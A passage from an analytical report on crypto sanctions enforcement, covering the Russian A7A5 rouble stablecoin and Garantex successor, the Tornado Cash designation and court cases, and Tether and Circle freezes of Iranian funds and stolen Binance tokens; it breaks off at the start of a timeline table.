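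TRM Labs found that Garantex's wallets started moving funds into A7A5 in January 2025, after Garantex executives met Shor's representatives to arrange a listing for the token. TRM takes this as a sign that the executives knew enforcement was coming. They may have, but Garantex had reason to prepare even without a tip-off, because it had been on a sanctions list for nearly three years and held much of its customers' money in a token that someone else could freeze.

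### Taking Tether out of the middle

Garantex could keep its people in Moscow and keep changing its wallets, but it depended on Tether as long as it used USDT. Tether cooperates with American investigators because its business depends on dollars and on the goodwill of the companies and governments that give it access to them. A7A5 replaced Tether with Old Vector, an issuer that had no comparable business to protect, much as a Chinese-made chip removes Nvidia from a sale. Old Vector can also block tokens, but it works with the people the sanctions were meant to stop.

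The reserves, which are supposed to hold one rouble on deposit for each token, are equally hard to reach. *What the A7A5 stablecoin did after Grinex collapsed* (Smart, Curtis and Gorbach, 2026), an analysis from the tracing firm Crystal Intelligence, says that PSB holds them but also refers to a deposit in a Kyrgyz bank. The United States could still threaten a Kyrgyz bank's access to dollars, but PSB had already lost its own, so a further designation would have little effect on it.

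Few suppliers outside Russia want to be paid in a rouble token such as A7A5. RUSI's *Enhancing the EU Response to Crypto-Enabled Sanctions Circumvention* argues that tokens are easy to create, but that their usefulness depends on liquidity, meaning whether holders can exchange them for USDT, dollars, renminbi or another currency that people outside the network will accept. Elliptic's figures, in cryptonewz's *Russian Ruble-Pegged Stablecoin Surpasses $100B in Transactions Less Than a Year*, show that A7A5 was mostly a bridge between roubles and USDT. Of $17.3 billion in exchange trades, $11.2 billion was between A7A5 and roubles and $6.1 billion between A7A5 and USDT.

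Tether was therefore involved again at the end of the chain. But users could keep their savings or trading balances in A7A5 and hold USDT only briefly, which left Tether much less to freeze and much less time to do it. Smart and colleagues point out that A7A5 ended up depending on a private dollar stablecoin, although its promoters had presented it as the opposite of one.

### From one exchange to a whole network

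The United States responded on 14 August 2025 by sanctioning Garantex again, along with Grinex, three Garantex executives and six related companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan (Mayer Brown, *Russia Ukraine Sanctions Update Month of August 2025*, 2025). The companies included A7 and Old Vector. Foreign banks that kept dealing with them risked secondary sanctions. Britain also sanctioned Grinex and Old Vector. Later measures extended further beyond the named companies (PISM; Walkers, *EU CryptoReg Roundup July 2026*, 2026).

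| Date | Who acted | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | EU | A ban on all dealings in A7A5 |
| April 2026 | EU, 20th package | Bans on dealings with Russian and Belarusian crypto providers, on trading another rouble stablecoin, RUBx, and the digital rouble, and on helping to build Russian crypto infrastructure |
| May 2026 | Britain | Restrictions on the wider A7 network, including the exchanges Exmo, Rapira, Bitpapa and HTX |
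| July 2026 | EU, 21st package | A transaction ban covering 14 platforms in Georgia, Panama, the UAE, the Marshall Islands, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus |
| October 2026 | United States | Designation of the whole A7 network, and a proposed ban on transfers involving its "sub-agents" |

The EU's October 2025 ban on A7A5 sanctioned a product rather than a person, a company or a territory, which Smart and colleagues say had effectively no precedent. The ban still applies if a new company starts issuing A7A5. By April 2026 the EU had gone further and banned dealings with a whole category of firm, so it no longer had to name each Russian exchange as it appeared. A successor could still register in another country, so the July package had to list platforms in Georgia and Panama one at a time.

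The EU bans bind only people and companies under EU law. A Kyrgyz exchange can therefore keep serving a Russian importer unless the exchange or its USDT supplier also wants European business.

On 1 October 2026, OFAC designated the A7 network as a significant transnational criminal organisation, and FinCEN proposed to ban US institutions from sending funds in transactions that involve the network's sub-agents, according to *Treasury Targets A7 Network Shadow Banking Ring Used by Iran* (2026). The Treasury says Iran has also used the network to evade sanctions. A notice from Targeted News Service shows that the proposed ban is based on the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act rather than Section 311, which FinCEN used against Huione. The Huione rule closed correspondent accounts, while this one would forbid the transfers themselves. Banks will still have to spot these transfers. FinCEN published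 an alert to help, but a sub-agent with an unfamiliar name may be as hard to recognise as Huione was.

### What the transfer figures measure

The A7A5 token was moving over $1 billion a day in August 2025, according to Elliptic's analysis in Cyprus Mail. The *Financial Times* then counted $6.1 billion in transfers in the weeks after the August sanctions, and treated this as evidence that the token had survived them. (Elliptic also reports $6.1 billion of USDT trades, but the match is a coincidence.) At the earlier pace, though, $6.1 billion would have taken about six days, so if the two counts are comparable, transfers had slowed sharply.

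| Who counted | Period | A7A5 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic | Launch to about the end of July 2025 | $41.2 billion |
| TRM Labs | 2025 | Over $72 billion |
| Elliptic | Roughly the first year | Over $100 billion |
| PSB | Launch to August 2026 | Nearly $140 billion |
| FinCEN | February 2025 to June 2026 | At least $179.1 billion |

FinCEN's total is well above the one PSB's chairman boasted of, as EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026) notes. The two tracing firms' figures also differ by more than a quarter for about the same period. These gaps suggest that the total depends heavily on what each source counts.

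The figures measure transfers of tokens, not trade. Suppose a Russian importer buys 100 million roubles' worth of tokens and sends them to an exchange. The exchange passes them to a payment agent, who sends them to a second exchange to be cashed. The blockchain records three transfers, so a single purchase adds 300 million roubles to the total. The total also includes transfers between the operators' own wallets and "wash trades", in which the same people act as both buyer and seller to make a market look busy.

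The supply of A7A5 has been around $500 million for much of its existence. FinCEN's total would require each of those tokens to change hands about 350 times in 17 months, or almost five times a week. That rate makes it hard to believe that most of the traffic paid for goods, though it doesn't prove that the traffic was false, because payment tokens can circulate quickly.

The raw record can be misleading. After the August 2025 sanctions, the operators destroyed more than 80% of the token's supply and reissued it at new addresses, according to the *Financial Times*. Tether uses the same kind of control to take tokens away from criminals. The operators used it to move tokens to addresses that were not yet on a sanctions list, so a compliance officer relying on the old list would have seen nothing wrong.

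Smart and colleagues tried to strip out the internal traffic. They estimate that about 19% of volume in mid-2026 was real activity by people, and they found about 250 addresses that behaved like human users and together moved roughly $6 million a month. They don't reconcile those figures with the "few billion dollars" of gross volume they report over three months, so the exact share is uncertain. The 19% estimate also shouldn't be applied to 2025, when the token was far busier.

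### Grinex closes and the token is parked

Grinex suspended all operations on 16 April 2026 after thieves took about 1 billion roubles ($13.7 million). It blamed Western intelligence services for the theft. ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026) reports that Chainalysis doubted this because the stolen money did not move as it usually does after a state attack. In late July, Elliptic said the only exchange where A7A5 had traded in any quantity was still unavailable, and no later report shows that Grinex has reopened.

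About $470 million of A7A5 was still nominally in circulation in August 2026, but four wallets held just over 99% of it. Three belonged to the operators and the fourth to the Grinex thief. More than 29,000 other addresses shared the rest. Net transfers had halved in April and stayed much lower afterwards.

Holders of A7A5 now have few ways to exchange it for dollars. Grinex was one of a handful of places that would redeem the token for roubles. The remaining options are mainly decentralised exchanges, programs that let users swap tokens with no company in between. A7A5 trades there in a repackaged form under a different name, so a firm that screens only for A7A5 would miss it. Smart and colleagues put this trade at under $1 million a month and falling. A small group of users still swaps A7A5 for USDT and cashes out through ordinary exchanges, but the market is too small for a company to pay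 for a $10 million shipment this way.

Elliptic concluded in July 2026 that sanctions had caused trading in the token to collapse. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026) reports its main finding, a 96% fall in average daily volume from the peak of July 2025. Two weeks later PSB's chairman, Pyotr Fradkov, claimed nearly $140 billion in turnover and said that 90% of the flow went towards Asia. The two claims about volume are compatible, because Fradkov gave a running total and Elliptic a current rate, although Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, writes that both can't be right.

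The claim about Asia is more doubtful. Smart and colleagues found that human-sized accounts were active at hours that fit the Moscow time zone, with no sign of users in East Asia. The method is imperfect because a Moscow agent who pays a Chinese factory also works Moscow hours. But if Chinese suppliers were accepting large amounts of the token, some of them should have been spending it during their own working day.

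### Did the sanctions only move the business?

There is a good case that the sanctions on Garantex failed. The exchange had its successor ready before the police acted, and within a few months the new token was carrying over $1 billion a day. Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026) reports that the volume of sanctions evasion by states rose 694% in 2025. In July 2026, PISM described sanctions as largely reactive, with a new channel often opening when an old one closes.

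The 694% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because once a government designates a network as large as A7, the network's transfers start to count as sanctions evasion and the total rises even if Russians do nothing new. PISM makes this point about a similar estimate from TRM Labs, and adds that investigators had become better at identifying A7's addresses.

The other view is that sanctions made the business narrower and more expensive. The evidence that it became narrower is fairly strong. Garantex's customers had used USDT, which almost all exchanges accept. Grinex's customers had a token that very few exchanges would take, and by the summer of 2026 they had nowhere to trade it in large amounts. There is much less evidence on cost. The spam studies could show what a seller lost when it changed banks, but nobody has published comparable figures for what Russian firms pay A7 to settle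 an invoice.

It's also hard to know how much of A7A5's decline the sanctions caused. At the end of 2025, Russia's central bank tightened controls on the card payments that ordinary people used to buy the token, and in April 2026 Grinex stopped taking card deposits. Grinex then lost $13.7 million in a theft, closed, and did not reopen. Garantex had lost about twice as much in March 2025 but had a working successor within days. Sanctions may explain the difference, because by 2026 far fewer exchanges and traders were willing to supply a new venue with USDT. It's equally possible that the operators had no replacement ready, or decided the token was no longer worth the trouble.

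PISM concluded that sanctions on crypto had produced "moderate results" overall, working increasingly well against centralised companies but less well against decentralised services, which have no company to sanction. That seems about right for A7A5, perhaps a little harsh, since PISM still counted Grinex as a key part of Russia's system three months after the exchange had closed. Smart and colleagues warn that the operators could bring the parked tokens back through new wallets and traders.

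A7's operators say more than $90 billion passed through its network in 2025. The company settles payments through agents abroad and can do much of that work without its token, A7A5. In RUSI's *Episode 4*, a podcast from October 2026, Elliptic's Tom Robinson similarly treats the token as only part of a much larger payment system. The same week, three of Russia's most senior officials joined A7's board, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Ministers Join Board of Key Trade Payments Firm A7* (2026). Unlike Huione's chairman, A7's managers need not worry about extradition while they stay in Russia, so enforcers have to put pressure on the foreign exchanges, brokers and banks that turn A7's roubles into money a supplier will accept.

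## Tornado Cash: sanctions on a mixer that no one operates

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs mainly on the Ethereum blockchain. Unlike Garantex, it needs no staff, servers or stock of tokens that Tether could freeze. Its developers launched it in 2019 as a set of smart contracts. In 2020 they gave up the power to change those contracts, so they could no longer shut them down. OFAC put Tornado Cash on the sanctions list on 8 August 2022, the first time it had designated software of this kind.

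The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including over $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. But $7 billion was roughly the total that had ever passed through it. Elliptic could tie about $1.5 billion of that to crime, though some of the rest may also have been criminal money that nobody had traced to an offence.

### How the mixer works

Anyone who knows a person's Ethereum address can see every payment to and from it. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe how Tornado Cash hides the trail. For a deposit of 1 ETH (Ethereum's own currency), the procedure goes roughly like this:

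1. The user's software picks two random numbers, *n* and *s*, which together make up a secret note. It turns them into a fingerprint, H(*n*, *s*), using a hash function. Anyone with the note can compute the fingerprint, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the note.
2. The user sends exactly 1 ETH to the contract along with the fingerprint, which the contract adds to a public list.
3. Later, the software publishes H(*n*) and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the user knows the numbers behind one of the fingerprints on the list, without revealing which one.
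4. The contract checks the proof. It also checks that H(*n*) has not appeared before, so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice. Then it pays 1 ETH to an address the user has chosen, usually a new one.

The sizes are fixed because someone who deposited and withdrew 3.7 ETH would be easy to spot. On Ethereum, the pools take deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ETH. A new address has no ETH to pay the network's transaction fee, and funding it from an old address would reveal the owner, so Tornado Cash lets users hire a "relayer". The relayer submits the withdrawal and keeps a small part of it, perhaps 0.02 ETH.

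How much privacy this gives depends on how many depositors a withdrawal could belong to. Suppose Ana is one of five people who each deposit 1 ETH. When 1 ETH is withdrawn to a new address, an observer who guesses that it is Ana's has a one in five chance of being right. If two of the others have already withdrawn to addresses known to be theirs, the observer can rule them out, and the chance rises to one in three. With 1,000 depositors, the initial chance would be one in 1,000, and with one depositor there would be no privacy.

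The same arithmetic makes a large theft hard to hide. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington 2026) reports that in November 2026 a hacker began sending tens of millions of dollars through the mixer after two months of inactivity. At early December prices, 100 ETH is worth just under $150,000, so hiding all $270 million would take more than 1,800 deposits in the largest pool. Cristodaro and colleagues counted only 1,294 deposits waiting there in June 2025. Unless the pool has grown a lot since, a thief moving that much would mostly be hiding among their own deposits.

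Most earlier mixers had an operator who held customers' coins and sent back different ones, so police could stop the service by finding the operator or the machines. German police seized ChipMixer's servers and about €44 million in bitcoin in March 2023. A US jury convicted Roman Sterlingov, despite his denials, of running another mixer, Bitcoin Fog, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

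Tornado Cash has no such operator for its pools. Holders of its governance token, TORN, vote on the project's affairs. In May 2023 an attacker gained full control of the voting but still could not alter the pools.

### Who refused to serve it

OFAC's designation gave US firms a reason to refuse anything connected with the listed addresses, and many did so within days.

| Intermediary | What it did | What limited the effect |
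|---|---|---|
| Website hosting | The main Tornado Cash sites went offline | The developers had published the site's code, so others could host copies |
| GitHub, which hosted the code | Removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts | It restored the code in September 2022, after OFAC said that publishing it was lawful |
| Infura and Alchemy, which run Ethereum nodes for wallets and apps | Blocked requests to the listed contracts | Anyone can run a node of their own |
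| Circle, issuer of the stablecoin USDC | Froze about $75,000 of USDC at listed addresses | ETH has no issuer |
| Some crypto exchanges | Blocked transactions with listed addresses | Users could trade elsewhere |
| Some Ethereum block builders and relays | Left the mixer's transactions out of blocks | Others put them in |

Circle's freeze made the USDC pools useless, but most of the money was in ETH. Tether did not freeze the listed addresses, saying that no authority had asked it to.

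Node providers probably mattered more than they appear to. Few people run their own Ethereum node, so a typical wallet sends its requests through one of a few companies. When those companies refuse, the user sees an error message and has to find another way to connect. Cristodaro and colleagues add that some wallets showed warnings or disabled the Tornado Cash page, and that well-known developers and auditors publicly distanced themselves. These measures left the contracts unchanged but made them harder to use, and Americans who used them also risked prosecution.

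### Why one willing block builder is enough

Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. A builder collects pending transactions, arranges them into a block and offers a payment to have it accepted. A relay checks the block and passes the offer to a validator, which Ethereum picks at random for each block. The validator usually takes the best offer. The validator can see who built the block and how much it pays, but not the transactions inside. Other validators then check that the block follows Ethereum's rules, which do not require checking transactions against the US sanctions list.

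A bank that turns a customer away stops the payment, at least until the customer finds another bank, but when a builder leaves out a transaction, another builder can pick it up. If builders responsible for 90% of blocks refuse a transaction and the rest are willing to include it, it waits ten blocks on average, or two minutes. If 99% refuse, the average wait is still only 20 minutes. In practice the delays were much shorter. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites earlier work that measured them in seconds.

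If enough validators had gone further and rejected any block that contained a Tornado Cash transaction, even willing builders could not have gotten those transactions onto the chain. Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt at this, and it would have risked splitting Ethereum in two.

The study did find that many builders refused to include the mixer's transactions, though it took a year. It matched blocks to their builders from September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it chooses who adds blocks, to December 2023. For most of that time, several large builders kept including the transactions. In late August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped. After that, nearly all the mixer transactions that large builders still handled went through one company, Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks.

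The study's regression estimates that Tornado Cash transactions appeared in roughly 1.4% of blocks before the change, and that the share then fell by about 0.2 of a percentage point, a drop with only weak statistical support. Most of the industry refused these transactions, but Titan and one other builder took them up. Excluding those two, the share fell by about 0.8 of a point, or two-thirds of the remaining builders' earlier level.

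Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile because it came to depend so heavily on one builder. That may be slightly overstated, since if Titan had also refused, users could still have waited longer for one of the many small builders or for a validator that assembled its own block. Still, because block building is so concentrated, a regulator would need to press only a few firms to make the mixer slower and less reliable.

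The study attributes the builders' change of mind to a Texas court ruling of 17 August 2023, which upheld the sanctions. The criminal charges that US prosecutors announced against two of the developers on 23 August may also explain it. The timing, "towards the end of August", fits either event, and a builder's lawyers might well have found an indictment more alarming than a civil judgment.

Validators were less cooperative. The two largest proposed 40% of blocks and included Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some smaller ones never did. Blocks with these transactions paid validators somewhat less than other blocks, which Brownworth and colleagues take as a sign that validators included them for philosophical rather than financial reasons. The inference is shaky, because adding a transaction can increase what a block pays even if the block still pays less than average. Validators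 may simply have chosen the best-paying block they were offered, as they usually do.

### How far usage fell

Everyone who measured the mixer's use found a steep fall after the designation, but the estimates range from 68% to over 90%.

| Who measured | What they compared | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Money flowing in during the 30 days after designation | 68% |
| TRM Labs | Volume before and after designation | About 85% |
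| Brownworth and colleagues | Average weekly deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum, January 2020 to August 2022 against August 2022 to December 2023 | 72% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, within a month of designation | Over 90% |

The total value sent through the mixer depends heavily on a few large users. One hacker with 5,000 ETH can add more to a week's total than several hundred people using the smallest pool, and totals in dollars also change with the price of ETH. A transaction count gives a 0.1 ETH deposit the same weight as a 100 ETH deposit, so it better reflects how many people were using the mixer.

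The two academic studies differ mostly in their estimates of weekly deposits before the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues found an average of 1,184 deposits a week before the sanctions and 307 afterwards. Cristodaro and colleagues also found that Ethereum activity settled in the low hundreds, but they put the earlier average at more than 3,800 a week. That can't be the average for the whole period before the sanctions, because it would come to about 500,000 deposits over two and a half years, and they counted only about 202,000 on Ethereum from the launch to June 2025. The 3,800 looks more like an average for the busiest weeks. The staff report's 72% is therefore the better estimate of the long-run fall on Ethereum.

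The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a mixer hides each user's deposit among the others. Cristodaro and colleagues report that Ethereum's pools, which had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months, and that balances were still falling in 2025. Brownworth and colleagues found that after an initial rush to withdraw, every pool except the largest came to hold more than its pre-sanctions average.

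That average includes the early months, when the pools were nearly empty, so the comparison is generous. But Cristodaro and colleagues' own totals support the staff report. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each pool leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, far more than would have remained after a loss of two-thirds. The pools had shrunk from their peak but were still large enough to be useful.

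However, new depositing addresses on Ethereum fell from about 297 a week to 70, according to the staff report. A large pool with few new depositors still provides some anonymity, but an observer can narrow the search by looking at when each deposit was made.

Neither study had a mixer unaffected by the sanctions to compare with. Crypto prices and trading slumped in 2022, so some users would have left even without sanctions. But the market is unlikely to explain most of the drop, which came suddenly, in the week of the designation, and on all three blockchains. BNB Smart Chain and Polygon lost nearly as large a share of activity as Ethereum, despite weaker ties to American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that wallets use the same compliance software on all three, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

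The sanctions' effect on laundering is harder to measure. North Korean hackers moved to Sinbad, a mixer with an operator, after Tornado Cash came under sanctions. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized Sinbad in November 2023. The following March, Elliptic linked new Tornado Cash deposits to the same hackers. They had returned to Tornado Cash, which police couldn't seize, even though it was still under sanctions and had lost most of its traffic.

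Lifting the sanctions in March 2025 made little difference at first. Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear rebound by 19 June, when their data end. Three months is not long for firms to change their compliance rules, and the developers were still facing criminal charges.

### Can OFAC sanction code that nobody owns?

Six Tornado Cash users, backed financially by the exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury a month after the designation. The case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, depended on the meaning of "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Texas trial court accepted that Tornado Cash was an association of people with an interest in the contracts, and compared the contracts to a standing offer that anyone may accept.

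The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. Its reasoning went in stages:

- Property, in ordinary usage, is something a person can own, and an owner can keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the unchangeable contracts. Even after the designation, a North Korean hacker could use them as freely as before.
- OFAC's own regulations count "contracts" as property, but a contract needs at least two parties. A person who uses these programs is not making an agreement with anybody.
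- The regulations also cover "services", which involve somebody doing something for somebody else. The court regarded the programs as a tool that people use, with no one performing the work.
- It made no difference that the developers and TORN holders might profit when more people used the mixer. A person can benefit from a thing without owning it.

The court left it to Congress to fill any gap in a law written in 1977. Its ruling covered only the contracts that no one could change. If someone holds a key that can alter or stop a contract, the argument about ownership is much weaker.

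A sensible objection to the court's reading is that the law exists to cut hostile states off from money, yet developers can now put a tool beyond its reach by permanently giving up control of it. That gives them a reason to give up control early, including the control they would need to shut out thieves. On the other hand, blocking property usually means stopping its owner from using it, which the designation couldn't do here. In practice it barred Americans from running a piece of software, and Congress had not clearly given the Treasury the power to do that.

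OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It had argued that this would end the lawsuit, but in April the Texas court declared the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Roman Semenov, a developer whom OFAC had sanctioned personally in August 2023, stayed on the list. The Treasury can still sanction people and list the addresses that thieves use.

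### The developers

Authorities could easily reach two of the three developers, but arresting them could not stop the software. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the designation. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. The judges held that the mixer worked as its developers had designed it to, so the developers were responsible for what it did. Six months later, the Fifth Circuit found that nobody owned the contracts. The two decisions don't strictly conflict, because developers can be guilty of building software even if they no longer control it.

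US prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, break sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Semenov has not come to the United States to face the charges. Storm, who lives there, went on trial in July 2025. The jury convicted him on the money-transmitting count, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two.

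Two weeks later, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. He said the department would not bring new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on where software was truly decentralised and only users controlled their money. But the department did not abandon Storm's conviction, and prosecutors later sought a second trial on the counts on which the jury had not agreed.

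Storm has asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, for an acquittal. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* sets out the arguments at a 2026 hearing. Storm's lawyer, Brian Klein, relied on *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court ruling about an internet provider whose customers pirated music, to argue that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent. Prosecutors replied that Storm had done much more than write code, having launched, maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees.

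Judge Failla asked a prosecutor whether maintaining the software was itself criminal. When the prosecutor said it could be, Failla replied, "You were better off before you started talking." She also warned both sides not to read much into her questions. At the end of August 2026, the request was still undecided and Failla had moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

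Whether anyone operated Tornado Cash depends on what the name covers. Nobody runs the pools, but people ran the website that most customers used to reach them, and they also arranged the system of relayers. In April 2022 the developers made the website block addresses on OFAC's sanctions list, but the underlying contracts still accepted those addresses, so customers who reached the pools another way avoided the block. For the prosecution, this is evidence that the developers had a business they could have policed and chose a token gesture. The defence can say the developers did as much as they could, since they no longer controlled the pools.

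### Lawful users

The argument for the mixer is that Ethereum offers little privacy. An employer who pays a salary in crypto can see where the employee sends it, and a charity, or anyone watching the charity, can see how much money a donor has left. One of the *Van Loon* plaintiffs had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting the attention of Russian hackers. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports the developers, describes the mixer as a tool for financial privacy.

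The designation did not distinguish among users. Americans with money in the pools had to apply for a licence to withdraw it. The day after the announcement, somebody sent small amounts of ETH from Tornado Cash to celebrities and crypto executives, who could not refuse it and so had technically received money from a sanctioned service. OFAC said it would not prioritize such cases.

But lawful users' deposits also help thieves hide theirs. Honest depositors don't intend this, but because of how the pools work, a thief who makes a few hundred deposits benefits from every honest one. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest narrower measures, such as blocking particular addresses or screening deposits. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and several colleagues have proposed a mixer in which users could prove that their money did not come from a list of known thefts, while keeping everything else private.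 That would protect the donor and the employee fairly well, as long as the list was accurate and up to date. It would have to be a new mixer, because nobody can add the feature to Tornado Cash.

No one can repair Tornado Cash either. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network's development, urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the cryptography behind such privacy apps is vulnerable to attack by today's computers, though Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. The contracts release deposits to anyone whose proof passes their check, so an attacker who could forge proofs could empty the pools. A company would suspend withdrawals while it fixed the fault, but no one can do this for Tornado Cash.

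## Stablecoin issuers: freezing Iranian funds and the Binance theft

Tether and the American company Circle can block any address that holds their stablecoins, USDT and USDC, whereas nobody can block a deposit in Tornado Cash's pools. Together they make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation (Weeks and Kharif, 2026, *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*). In 2026 Tether froze money belonging to Iran's central bank, and on 29 October both companies froze tokens that thieves were moving out of Binance. The freezes stopped a large part of the theft and probably a much smaller part of Iran's trade.

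### How an issuer freezes a token

A stablecoin is a smart contract that keeps a list of addresses and the balance at each one. When someone sends 100 USDC, the contract subtracts 100 from one entry and adds 100 to another. The issuer also builds in a second list, the blacklist, and a freeze adds an address to it:

1. **The request.** A police force, a victim or a tracing firm sends the issuer an address and says why it should act.
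2. **The decision.** The issuer's staff decide whether to freeze. Nothing in the contract makes them wait for a judge.
3. **The signature.** Only certain keys can change the blacklist. Circle's contract gives the job to one designated address. Tether divides it among several keyholders, so one proposes the freeze and others confirm it.
4. **The block.** Once the change is on the blockchain, which on Ethereum usually takes well under a minute, the contract rejects any attempt to send tokens from that address.

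An address blacklisted by a stablecoin issuer can't send that issuer's token. It can't receive USDC either, though it can still receive USDT. The freeze covers only the issuer's own token, so the holder can still spend any ether at the same address. A chip maker would have a similar power if it could switch off a processor after selling it.

Most of the delay in freezing funds comes before the last step. Tether requires several keyholders to approve a freeze, which guards against a rogue employee, but the proposal appears on the public blockchain before the freeze is confirmed. AMLBot, a compliance company, calculated in 2025 that holders had moved about $78 million of USDT during that gap since 2017. That is a small amount compared with the billions Tether has frozen.

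Frozen tokens stay where they are, and the issuer keeps the dollars backing them in its reserves. It goes on earning interest on those dollars, which at 4% would come to $40 million a year on $1 billion. Returning the money takes another step, which varies by issuer. Tether can destroy the frozen tokens and issue the same number to someone else. Circle has agreed to create replacement tokens if prosecutors win their case over the Binance theft, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026). BitGo, which issues a smaller stablecoin, USD1, for World Liberty Financial, a venture backed by President Trump's family, can move frozen tokens to a new address without the holder's consent.

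### Why a company in El Salvador obeys Washington

Tether is based in El Salvador, and no American regulator licenses USDT. A US court would struggle to enforce an order there. But Tether backs its tokens with well over $100 billion of US government debt, and a New York firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, holds much of it. The United States could block those assets or sanction Tether itself, and few banks or exchanges would then handle USDT.

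Obeying also costs Tether little. A bank that drops a risky customer loses the fees, but Tether keeps the reserves behind the tokens it freezes. It may lose some users who want money that nobody can block, though most of them have stayed so far.

Tether has become more cooperative. In 2022 it did not freeze the Tornado Cash addresses. In December 2023 it began freezing every address on OFAC's list without waiting for a request, and it brought the FBI and the Secret Service onto its platform. In 2025 it blocked wallets alongside the police operation to seize Garantex.

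Congress wrote part of this arrangement into law with the GENIUS Act of July 2025, the first federal law on stablecoins. Under the Act, a foreign company's token may be offered on American exchanges only if the company has the technical ability to freeze it and obeys lawful US orders to do so. To qualify fully, the company must also meet three conditions:

- A foreign regulator supervises it under rules that the US Treasury judges comparable to the American ones.
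- It registers with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator.
- It keeps enough reserves at US financial institutions to pay its American customers, unless the two countries have agreed otherwise.

If a foreign issuer disobeys an order, the Treasury can declare it non-compliant, and exchanges that serve Americans must then stop trading its token. The Act puts pressure on the issuer through the exchanges, much as Section 311 puts pressure on a foreign bank through American banks. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, and a broader ban on selling unapproved stablecoins to Americans begins in July 2028. Tether has prepared for this by launching a second token, USAT, through a federally chartered bank. These rules don't threaten A7A5's issuer, because it has no American market to lose.

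### Iran's money in USDT

Iranian banks can't reach the dollar system, so Iranian companies trade through what American officials call shadow banking. Front companies and exchange houses in places such as Dubai and Hong Kong collect oil money and pay suppliers on behalf of clients in Iran. USDT suits this work because one front company can use it to pay another in minutes without a bank's approval.

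Elliptic reported in January 2026 that Iran's central bank had also acquired at least $507 million of USDT, probably to support the rial and pay for trade. In July the United States designated wallets tied to the bank, and Tether froze $131 million. Tether says its Iran-related freezes for the year total nearly $550 million. In September, Senate Democratic investigators nevertheless called USDT a key part of Iran's shadow banking.

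Both claims can be true. Chainalysis estimated that all crypto activity in Iran came to about $7.8 billion in 2025, with more than $3 billion going to addresses it linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of the armed forces that controls much of the economy. Tether's freezes in 2026 equal about 7% of that 2025 total and less than a fifth of the amount linked to the Guard Corps. The July freeze alone equals about a quarter of the central bank's known purchases.

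These shares are rough because the flows are for 2025 and the freezes for 2026, and the $7.8 billion includes other coins and the savings of ordinary Iranians trying to escape inflation. Flows also count the same money each time it moves, while an issuer can freeze it only once. If $10 million passes through five wallets in a month, the flow is $50 million, and freezing all $10 million would look like a 20% success rate.

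Even so, most of the money seems to have got through. Losing $550 million hurts a government short of dollars, and the risk of a freeze makes USDT a dangerous place to keep savings. That risk matters less to a front company that holds the token for an hour between selling oil and paying a supplier. Iran can also fall back on Russia's A7 network.

### The first hour of the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance wallets on ten blockchains, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance*. They got in through an employee's computer. The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea rejects the accusation, according to Radar Digital's *Binance restores 95% after US$ 6.3 billion hack* (2026). Binance had been a target of this kind of enforcement for years, and after the theft it needed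 other companies to freeze money on its behalf.

The timeline below combines TRM's record, as given in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), with Chowdhary's reconstruction in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
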